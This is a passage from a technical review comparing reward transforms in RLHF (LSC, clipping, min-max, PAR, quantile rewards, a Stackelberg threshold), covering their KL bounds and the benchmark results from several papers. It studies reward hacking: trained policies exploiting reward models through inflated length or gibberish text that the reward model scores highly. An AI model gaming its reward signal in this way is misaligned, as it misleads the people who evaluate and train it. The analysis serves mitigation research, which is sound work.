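| The same, then whiten over the batch (GDPO) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.012 |
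| Add, then divide by the root of the summed correlations (CorrGRPO) | 1 | 2.9 | 0.035 |

Two schemes can reach the same optimum through a change in β only if they give the reward models the same relative weights. The log-sigmoid sum, like the single log-sigmoid, has no fixed conversion factor for β.

The standard deviation of the sum also depends on how the rewards are correlated. For two whitened rewards with correlation ρ, it is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1 at ρ = −0.5 and about 1.7 at ρ = 0.5. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict at first and the policy learns to combine them, their correlation rises and the effective KL coefficient under MO-GRPO falls during training. GDPO's final whitening step removes this drift.

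## Transforms with a ceiling and a floor

LSC sets an upper limit on rewards but no lower limit. Several other transforms keep every reward between two fixed values, which limits how far the optimal policy can move, whatever scores the reward model produces.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and B. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator lies between 1 and exp(B/β), and so does Z, because it is an average of these numerators. The optimal policy therefore can't raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(B/β).

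A limit on the KL divergence follows from a comparison with the reference policy, whose own KL is zero. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective, so β times its KL can't exceed its gain in average reward. That gain is at most B, so the KL is at most B/β. The same holds for a policy from a run that stopped early, as long as it does no worse on the objective than the reference policy. (At the optimum, the KL is also at most B²/(8β²), which is the tighter limit when B/β is below 8.)

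The argument gives no bound on the KL for raw scores, because the possible gain has no limit. LSC keeps the reward u from rising above zero, so the gain is at most the reference policy's average of −u, and the KL is at most that average divided by β. In the example with responses A, B and C and a reference score of 2, that average is 1.49.

A ceiling guarantees less as β gets smaller. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 10 nats and a factor of about 22,000. With β = 0.005, they are 200 nats and a factor of about 10⁸⁷, so they rule out almost nothing.

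### Rare responses with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show a danger of leaving scores without a ceiling. They prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t², while a new policy exceeds t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. For any large t, the new policy's average score is at least about 10 points higher. The table compares its KL divergence from the reference policy with the divergence the same change produces when the reference scores have an exponential tail.

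| t | How often the new policy exceeds t | KL if the tail is 1/t² | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points at a KL of only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so their real quality hardly changes. If true quality follows a bell curve, a KL this small can raise its average by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The formula for the optimal policy also cannot be used, because Z is infinite at every β.

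Lowering β can work better when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that it raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and if quality and the errors are both light-tailed and independent of each other. They add that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked similar and the larger one's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings reached only 2.24 on the larger model, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. So the danger looks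 hypothetical for these two models, although reinforcement learning might find exploits that a short search misses.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the low-KL policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve quality.

A ceiling on each response's reward removes the problem. If no response can get more than 10 points, using an extreme one 1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average. The ceiling has to apply to individual responses, because Kwa's group point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score would make the problem worse. Once that average is high, the policy can improve the objective only by lowering its KL, and rare, extreme hacks keep the average high with the least KL. They also expect problems if training holds the KL at a target, as Ziegler's controller does, because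 the policy can then raise its score by making its hacks more extreme and letting quality fall.

Even with a ceiling, a response that hacks the reward model can still get as much reward as the best honest response. A sigmoid also doesn't change which samples rank highest, so it can't help methods that keep only samples above some score. Kwa's group prove that, for these methods, stricter selection eventually yields samples no better than average if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed.

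### Clipping and min-max

The simplest ceiling is a hard clip. Clipping the scores of A, B and C (0, 2 and 6) to between 0 and 2 gives both B and C a score of 2. At β = 1, the optimal shares are then 17%, 62% and 21%, whereas C's share under raw scores is 93.5%. Responses at the ceiling keep their relative frequencies from the reference policy, so B stays three times as common as C.

A moving ceiling protects less against reward hacking than a fixed one. The baselines that Fu and colleagues compare with PAR include one that clips scores to within one running standard deviation of the running mean. If the policy learns a hack, its average score rises, and so does the ceiling.

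Another of their baselines, min-max scaling, computes

(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min),

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores so far. The result lies between 0 and 1, but at any moment this is a plain rescaling, which multiplies the effective KL coefficient by the range. If the range is 8 points, β = 0.05 acts like 0.4. If the policy then finds a hack that widens the range to 24, β acts like 1.2. The discovery of an extreme hack thus triples the KL penalty, and because the recorded range never shrinks, the penalty stays that strong. This may well restrain hacking, but it also shrinks every ordinary difference between responses to a third of its former size.

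*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, tests fixed ceilings in reward-guided search (ARGS), which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. At each step, ARGS takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and adds that score times 1/β to the token's log-probability. The test used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and values of 1/β from 0.5 to 2. At the larger values, unclipped scores produced higher average rewards, but GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as at least equal to the unguided model's.

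Capping the scores at 5 or 2 lowered the average reward and improved GPT-4's ratings, and with a cap of 2 there was no sign of hacking. However, complete answers from the unguided model averaged 2.76 in the paper's main test on this dataset, which is already above that cap. A cap of 2 therefore probably removed much of the signal, and the answers may have shown no sign of hacking because the guidance changed them so little.

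### The chance of winning as the reward

Fu's group derive PAR from two design principles. The reward should have upper and lower limits, because very large rewards are hard for PPO's critic to predict. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they find low scores safer to optimize than high ones. A sigmoid of the centered score does both:

PAR(x, y) = average over reference responses of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

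The reference responses come from the supervised fine-tuned model, ten per prompt by default. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so its centered scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Each term is the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the policy's response to the reference response. Training on PAR therefore maximizes the policy's predicted win rate against the starting model. With enough reference responses, the starting model's average reward is 0.5, since two random samples from the same model are equally likely to win. The average reward can then rise by at most 0.5, so the KL is at most 0.5/β.

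When both use a single reference response with the same score, LSC is the logarithm of PAR. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 10% to 50% adds as much reward under PAR as raising it from 50% to 90%. Under LSC, the first improvement adds almost three times as much as the second. PAR flattens at both ends, so the policy gains little reward from improving a response that is far worse than the reference.

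| Distance from the reference score, up or down | Slope of PAR | Local effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4β |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5β |
| 4 | 0.018 | 57β |

A team that switches from raw scores to PAR without changing β therefore makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward. In the A, B, C example with a reference score of 2, the optimal shares at β = 1 are about 47%, 34% and 19%, only 0.05 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.25, they are 12%, 27% and 61%. Raw scores at the same KL would give the hack 63% rather than 61%, so the sigmoid hardly helps here.

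With B as the reference, B sits at the steepest point of the curve. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.12, 0.50 and 0.98, so C leads B by more than B leads A. Drawing many reference responses from the reference policy works better, because most of them are A. The rewards become 0.34, 0.68 and 0.94, and at β = 0.25 the shares are 21%, 41% and 39%. At the same KL, raw scores would give B 29% and C, the hack, 44%.

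Fu and colleagues also give a theorem about stability. If every token's reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the discounted sum of rewards from any token onward has a variance of at most 1/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Their experiments used γ = 0.999, which gives a bound of one million. But the PAR reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so the variance can't exceed 0.25, a far tighter bound. Either bound would also apply to min-max scaling, so the theorem explains little about why PAR in particular should work.

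The limits on the optimum don't explain much either, because Fu's group compared the transforms at β = 0.005, where the KL limit is 100 nats. If raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum can still make a rare hack more than a million times as likely. If PAR prevents hacking at such a small β, the reason is more likely to be in the course of training. A response with a 98% chance of winning gains only 0.01 from another point of raw score, so the policy has little to learn from raising the score further.

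### Ranks under the reference policy

PAR still depends on the spread of the raw scores. If you multiply all the scores by a large number, the sigmoid approaches a step function, and PAR approaches the quantile reward of Matrenok and colleagues, which is the share of reference samples that a response outscores. Balashankar and colleagues use the same reward except that they count ties differently.

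The quantile reward q fixes the whole distribution of rewards, whereas whitening fixes only the mean and standard deviation. For the reference policy's own samples, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if ties are negligible, so for every prompt,

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The KL of the optimal policy is its average reward divided by β, minus log Z. For small β, the average reward is close to 1 − β and log Z is close to 1/β + log β, so the KL is close to log(1/β) − 1. This value depends only on β, not on the prompt, the policy or the reward model.

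| β | KL at the optimum | Average quantile | Largest possible rise in a response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 nats | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 nats | 90% | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 2.0 nats | 95% | 20 times |
| 0.005 | 4.3 nats | 99.5% | 200 times |

These limits are far tighter than those from the range of the reward alone, which at β = 0.1 were 10 nats and a factor of 22,000. A hack that tops the ranking gets a reward of 1, but the next-best 1% of responses get at least 0.99, so the added probability is spread across them too. At β = 0.05, training on quantiles can multiply a hack's probability by at most 20, compared with about 240 for PAR and 2,200 for LSC on the bell-curve scores. A hack that the reference policy writes once in a million samples therefore stays extremely rare with quantiles.

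With Z known, the formula for the optimal policy gives a target for each stored response:

log(π/π_ref) = q/β − log Z.

At β = 0.1, log Z is 7.7. A response at the 95th percentile should become 6 times as likely, one at the 77th should stay as likely as it was, and the median response should become one-fifteenth as likely. Matrenok's method, QRPO, fits the policy to these targets by minimizing squared error. On programming problems, where the raw reward was the share of tests passed, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, the best of the alternatives. DPO and the other alternatives learn from pairs of responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantile transform.

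The code has to estimate q from a limited number of reference samples. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound under which an estimate from 100 samples is, with 95% probability, within 0.14 of the true value for every response at once. That error could amount to 2.7 nats at β = 0.05. Sampling also creates a ceiling, because every response that beats all 100 samples gets the same top reward of 1. About 1% of the reference policy's output lies above the best of 100 samples, so even as β approaches zero, the optimal policy typically makes a rare hack only about a hundred times as likely as the reference policy does.

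Knowing the distribution also lets engineers choose a further transform once and reuse it for other models. Balashankar and colleagues did this for best-of-4 sampling, where a system draws four responses and keeps the best one. They used e^(10q), which gets steeper toward the top instead of leveling off, and win rates rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization over the best competing method. To defend against attackers who resample until they get a harmful answer, they used −e^(−10q), which does level off, and gained up to 5%. So even apart from reward hacking, a transform that levels off doesn't suit every use.

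### A threshold derived from game theory

Wang and colleagues ask which reward with a given range would serve the user best. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the reward provider moves first and the language model responds. The provider chooses rewards between 0 and B to maximize the user's average utility, and the model then adopts the optimal policy for those rewards.

Raising one response's reward by a small amount changes the average utility by

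(1/β) · π(y | x) · [utility of y − average utility under π].

This is positive for every response whose utility is above the policy's average, so the provider should raise the reward for those responses to the maximum, B. Responses below the average should get 0. The best reward is therefore a step function whose threshold for each prompt is the resulting policy's average utility on that prompt.

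The rewards of 0 and 3 in the earlier example about political bias are such a step, with B = 3 and β = 1. They raised the neutral answer's share from 10% to 69%, which makes the average utility 1.69. This average is the threshold, and it does lie between the user's values for the two answers, 1 and 2. In general, the code finds the threshold by sampling responses from the reference policy (ten per prompt in the experiments) and repeatedly halving an interval.

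Because a step treats two nearly equal responses very differently if they fall on either side of it, the paper mostly uses a smooth version,

B · σ(α(r(x, y) − threshold)),

where α controls the steepness. PAR with one reference response has the same form, with B = 1, α = 1 and the reference score as the threshold.

The paper concludes that using the learned reward directly is suboptimal, but this holds only at a fixed β. The step is optimal for a limited reward range but not for a limited KL. The tilted policy for raw scores maximizes the average score minus β times the KL, so no policy with the same KL can have a higher average score. A transform can achieve a higher average score than raw scores only by moving the policy further from the reference policy, which lowering β would also do.

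The derivation also assumes that the reward model's score is the user's true utility, so it doesn't account for reward hacking. In the A, B, C example with B = 1 and β = 0.25, the threshold is 5.2. Only C gets the reward, and its share is 86%.

The experiments applied the smooth version to ARGS and to controlled decoding, which trains a small network to predict the final reward of a partial response. They used two 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets. They left out controlled decoding for the Llama model because it failed even with unshaped rewards. The threshold reward gave the highest average score in all six remaining comparisons. With ARGS on the Qwen model, it reached 3.33 on one dataset, against 3.23 for unshaped scores and 2.76 without guidance. The same reward model both guided and graded these answers. In three further tests, a different reward model also gave the threshold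 version higher scores, though in one test the gap was small (−4.52 against −4.58).

GPT-4 rated the threshold version's answers as better than or equal to those from training on unshaped scores in 67% of cases on average. This is weaker evidence of improvement than a 67% win rate, because ties count as successes. Two equally good methods would also get 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

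The comparison also held β fixed at the best value for unshaped scores. At its threshold, the smooth reward has a slope of Bα/4, which was between 3.75 and 5 for the tuned settings listed in the paper for these models. Near the threshold, a small increase in score therefore raised the smooth reward several times as much as the unshaped reward, while the ceiling limited the gain from higher scores. This combination may be useful, but the tests don't compare methods at equal KL, and the paper leaves training with the threshold reward to future work.

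### One hack under equal limits

All the rewards in the next table have a range of at most 1, so at β = 0.25 none of them can make a response more than 55 times as likely.

| Transform | Rewards for A, B, C | A | B | C (hack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 2, then divide by 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Quantile, ties counted as half | 0.30, 0.75, 0.95 | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| PAR, many reference responses | 0.34, 0.68, 0.94 | 21% | 41% | 39% |
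| PAR, B as the reference | 0.12, 0.50, 0.98 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| Min-max | 0, 0.33, 1 | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Stackelberg step | 0, 0, 1 | 9% | 5% | 86% |

The hack's share ranges from 24% to 86%, depending on where the curve flattens relative to the scores of the good responses and the hack. The clip does best because its ceiling is exactly B's score, but nobody could arrange that without knowing in advance which response was the hack. If C were an excellent response that deserved its 6, the transforms would rank in the opposite order.

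### What the flattening costs

Flattening removes real differences between responses as well as false ones. Suppose two responses score 4 and 5 points above the reference response. At β = 0.05, PAR raises the better one's probability relative to the other by only 25%, while raw scores would multiply it by 485 million. Whether the first increase seems too small or the second too large depends on whether you trust the reward model at that level. In one of Wang's tests with controlled decoding, a hard cap reduced the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the 2.95 without any guidance.

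A weak reference makes this worse. If the supervised fine-tuned model does poorly on a prompt, the policy's responses soon score higher than all the reference responses, and then PAR and the quantile both stay near 1 whatever the policy generates. Newer reference responses from a better policy would make the rewards distinguish between responses again, but they would also move the ceiling. If the better policy had already learned a hack, the new zero point would include the hack's inflated scores.

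Generating and scoring the reference responses also takes computing time. With 40,000 prompts and 100 responses each, there are four million texts. Engineers can do this once, before training, but must repeat the scoring whenever the reward model changes. Clipping and min-max need no reference responses, but they use one scale for all prompts, so all the responses to a prompt with a high offset can score at the ceiling.

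## Head-to-head tests of reward hacking

Fu and colleagues report the broadest direct comparison of these transforms, in two studies in the 2026 revision of their paper. For the first, they fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and trained a reward model from the same base. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO with each of nine rewards, using β = 0.005 and making one pass through about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the final policies' answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, and to score the policies on MT-Bench.

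Three of the nine rewards come from changes to the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models. ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output. The third adds the squared-score penalty from *Safe RLHF*.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
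| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Squared-score penalty | 0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| ODIN | 0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Running standardization | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping to one running standard deviation | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Five of the nine policies almost never beat the model they started from. When a user asked for slides about chips in aerospace, a policy trained on unshaped scores began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and continued in the same style. ODIN produced the longest answers, although its quality score is meant to ignore length. The failure of the squared-score penalty isn't surprising, because its weight of 0.005 shrinks even wide score gaps by only about a fifth.

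The failure of clipping is more interesting because Fu et al. recommend bounded rewards, and clipped rewards are bounded at every step. But the clipping bounds move with the running mean, and such bounds evidently aren't enough to prevent reward hacking.

The gap between PAR and min-max is small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The group report no repeat runs with other random seeds.

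### Longer training and other curves

A second pass through the prompts separated the leaders. With min-max and WARM, win rates fell during the second epoch, while PAR's stayed high.

Fu and colleagues also compared several S-shaped curves, each with and without subtracting a reference score. The centered versions consistently had higher win rates. A plain sigmoid of the raw score did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference response, and using ten references instead of one made little difference. The advantage of centering fits the theory, since each prompt's arbitrary score offset affects training when the transform is curved. If a prompt's responses score around 3 before training, the plain sigmoid has a slope of 0.045 there, compared with 0.25 at zero.

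One curve, σ(3(d − 3)), where d is the score minus the reference score, rises slowly at first and then steeply. It gave low win rates early in training and reward hacking later. At d = 0 its slope is about 0.0004, so the policy gets almost no learning signal. The slope peaks at 0.75 when d = 3, where the reward model predicts a 95% chance of beating the reference. The judge's preferences stop tracking these predictions closely above about 80%, so score increases raise the reward most in a range where the scores are less reliable.

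### Four models and three algorithms

In the second study, the group used about 43,000 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They compared PAR only with unshaped scores, on four base models, using PPO, GRPO and A2C, an older method that has a critic but doesn't clip its policy updates. The percentages are win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model.

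| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declines after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | Unshaped falls to 40%; PAR holds near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped falls to 0%; PAR stable | Unshaped falls from about 50% to 0%; PAR improves modestly | Both slip a little late in training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unshaped collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Unshaped falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62% |
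| Qwen3-4B | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped reaches 84%; PAR reaches 81% |

PAR made no clear difference on Qwen3-4B with any algorithm. The group suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning makes it less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they didn't test this.

Some of the worst failures involved more than reward hacking. When Gemma2-9B collapsed under PPO, its reward-model score collapsed too. A policy that exploits a reward model gets a high score, so the drop points to unstable training. Preventing that instability is useful, but it's a different benefit from making the reward harder to exploit.

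DPO, which needs no reward model, often did as well or better. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO. It also scored higher than both GRPO runs on Gemma2-9B.

Two authors checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, by comparing 200 pairs of responses. One preferred the policy's response to the starting model's in 70% of pairs, the other in 71.5%, and GPT-5-nano in 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. All 200 policy responses came from PPO runs with PAR on Gemma2-2B, so the check supports the judge's rating of PAR but doesn't compare PAR with any other reward.

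Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays near its peak win rate for longer, so engineers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The reward curve also levels off during this period, which gives them a signal to stop.

### How much is a stronger KL penalty?

The training details list a single β, 0.005, but how strongly it penalizes the policy relative to the reward depends on the reward's scale. The paper doesn't report the spread of the raw scores, so the size of this effect can only be illustrated with an example.

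Suppose the starting model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, and the running range for min-max is 8 points. PAR uses one reference response with a score of 0, and LSC uses the 85th percentile, 1.04, as its reference score. The table gives the local effective KL coefficient for responses at three scores.

| Reward | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | AlpacaEval win rate |
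|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Running standardization | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.03% |
| LSC | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 47.6% |
| Min-max | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.28 | 70.8% |

Min-max and PAR, the two rewards with the strongest penalty at the start of training, also have the highest win rates. Min-max only rescales the scores at any given moment, yet it accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 0.1% to 70.8%.

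When Fu's group raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 with unshaped scores, the reward model's score fell and the win rate improved. Capping the unshaped scores had a similar effect. They present both results as support for bounded rewards, but the first was obtained without bounding the reward. The only unshaped run in the benchmark table uses β = 0.005, so PAR's lead over a well-tuned KL penalty is unknown.

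The theoretical limit on KL divergence is too loose at β = 0.005 to explain PAR's protection, but a steadier critic might explain it. The group's plots show a lower and smoother critic loss with PAR than with unshaped scores. But the loss is a squared error, so dividing every reward by 8 would divide the loss by 64 even if the critic's relative error stayed the same. A fairer measure would be the fraction of the variance in returns that the critic predicts.

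The researchers see the smaller effect under GRPO as support for the critic explanation, because GRPO has no critic. However, GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any difference in scale between PAR and unshaped scores. Switching to GRPO therefore removes two possible causes, the critic and the difference in scale. The learning rates also differed, with Llama's ten times higher under GRPO than under PPO.

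Under GRPO, only the transform's curvature still has an effect, but it can change the sign of a response's advantage. In the running example, the three responses score 0, 2 and 6, so the group mean is 2.67. The good response, B, scores 2 and has a negative advantage, so GRPO makes it less likely. With PAR and many reference responses, the rewards become 0.34, 0.68 and 0.94, which puts B slightly above the mean. In the experiments, PAR finished about 10 points ahead on Llama and 3 points behind on Qwen. The test set had 256 prompts, so the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, and only the Llama result is distinguishable from noise.

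Training with each reward at several values of β and plotting win rate against KL divergence would show what the bend contributes under PPO. If the points for unshaped scores, min-max and PAR fell on the same curve, the transforms would differ only in how far they let the policy move. If PAR's points were higher, the bend would be improving the policy at a given KL divergence. Another pair of runs would isolate the critic's effect. In the example, raw scores divided by 8 with β = 0.005 have the same optimum as raw scores with β = 0.04, so any difference between those runs must come from the training process.

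The small effect on peak quality suggests that the curves would lie close together. If PAR improved the policy at every distance, its best checkpoint should clearly beat the best unshaped one. However, PAR held up longer than min-max in the second epoch, which a fixed multiple of β wouldn't obviously explain. Min-max's effective penalty on movement is about the same at all scores, while PAR's grows as the scores rise, so the bend in PAR's transform may well help keep the policy near its peak.

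### Two results for LSC

Wang and colleagues found that LSC beat raw scores at every level of KL divergence. Fu's group also found that LSC did far better than raw scores, 47.6% against 0.1%, and the LSC policy scored higher on MT-Bench than the starting model and slightly higher than WARM's. But LSC still failed to prevent reward hacking in Fu's runs, which suggests that it is not enough protection by itself.

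The KL coefficient is probably the main reason for the difference. For helpfulness, Wang's group trained LSC policies with β between 0.02 and 0.14, 4 to 28 times Fu's value. It seems unlikely that their policies avoided hacking only because training ended early, since they used a higher learning rate and trained on 640,000 responses (20,000 steps with batches of 32), compared with roughly 33,000 in one of Fu's runs.

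Fu's runs may also have used less accurate reference scores. Wang's group estimated the 85th percentile from 64 samples per prompt. If Fu's group used ten samples, as they did for PAR, their estimate would typically be off by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for a direct estimate from 64 samples. Such errors move the bend up on some prompts and down on others.

The studies also used different policies, reward models and judges. Running LSC and PAR over the same range of β would resolve most of the disagreement.

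### Independent comparisons

In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PAR as a baseline for their own method. Their method uses the policy's internal representations of the responses in a batch to find high-scoring responses that would pull the policy in an unusual direction, then replaces them with other responses to the same prompt. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using either the ArmoRM reward model on HH-RLHF prompts or right-or-wrong rewards on math problems.

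| | GRPO | GRPO with PAR | GEOALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 1.7B model, judge's score from 0 to 1 | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| HH-RLHF, 4B model | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Math, 1.7B model, accuracy | 39.8% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Math, 4B model | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.9% |

PAR's gains are small on HH-RLHF and absent on math. When Zhou and colleagues flipped 5% of the math rewards for the smaller model, accuracy fell to 37.0% with plain GRPO and 36.6% with PAR.

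These numbers may be weak evidence about PAR, though. A math answer gets a reward of 0 or 1, and any increasing function of a two-valued reward only shifts and rescales it. GRPO cancels both changes, so the advantages with and without PAR should be practically identical, and the differences of half a point or less are noise. The HH-RLHF runs may have the same problem. ArmoRM's average score was about 0.05 before training and 0.084 after. Even for a response 0.2 above its reference, the sigmoid's slope is 99% of its maximum. Unless the code enlarged the scores first, PAR was nearly linear in these runs too.

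*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares KL penalties with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly affect the reward. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately and used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of chat instructions, and the last two give accuracy on grade-school math problems.

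| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

On the math task with a language model as judge, a tuned KL penalty raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5% without any change to the reward. This improvement is similar in size to the one Fu's group report for PAR, and it shows why an undertuned KL penalty is a weak baseline. With the more reliable rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points.

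The same researchers also plotted quality against KL divergence for runs with periodic reference resets, and these runs beat every fixed β they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty. So a method can do better than the KL penalty's tradeoff curve, and this kind of plot can show it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, and gives less weight in the update to responses whose sign flips easily. The paper reports higher win rates than reward-model ensembles and several other defenses in most settings, but the named baselines don't include a reward transform. The weights depend on differences within a group and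 on a threshold that adapts to each batch, so neither a prompt offset nor a rescaling of the scores affects them.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) introduces CALIF, a reward calibrated against a reference model, for instructions that a program can check, and tests it with and without the KL penalty. At the usual β of 0.001, CALIF's responses had a 78.1% win rate against the standard method's, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol with ties counted as half. CALIF also reduced reward hacking at β = 0, where the penalty is removed. Since no increasing transform of the score changes the optimum at β = 0, CALIF's protection there must come from changing the ranking of responses or the course of training. CALIF still requires running the reference model on every prompt, so that model may provide some of the restraint that normally comes from the KL penalty.
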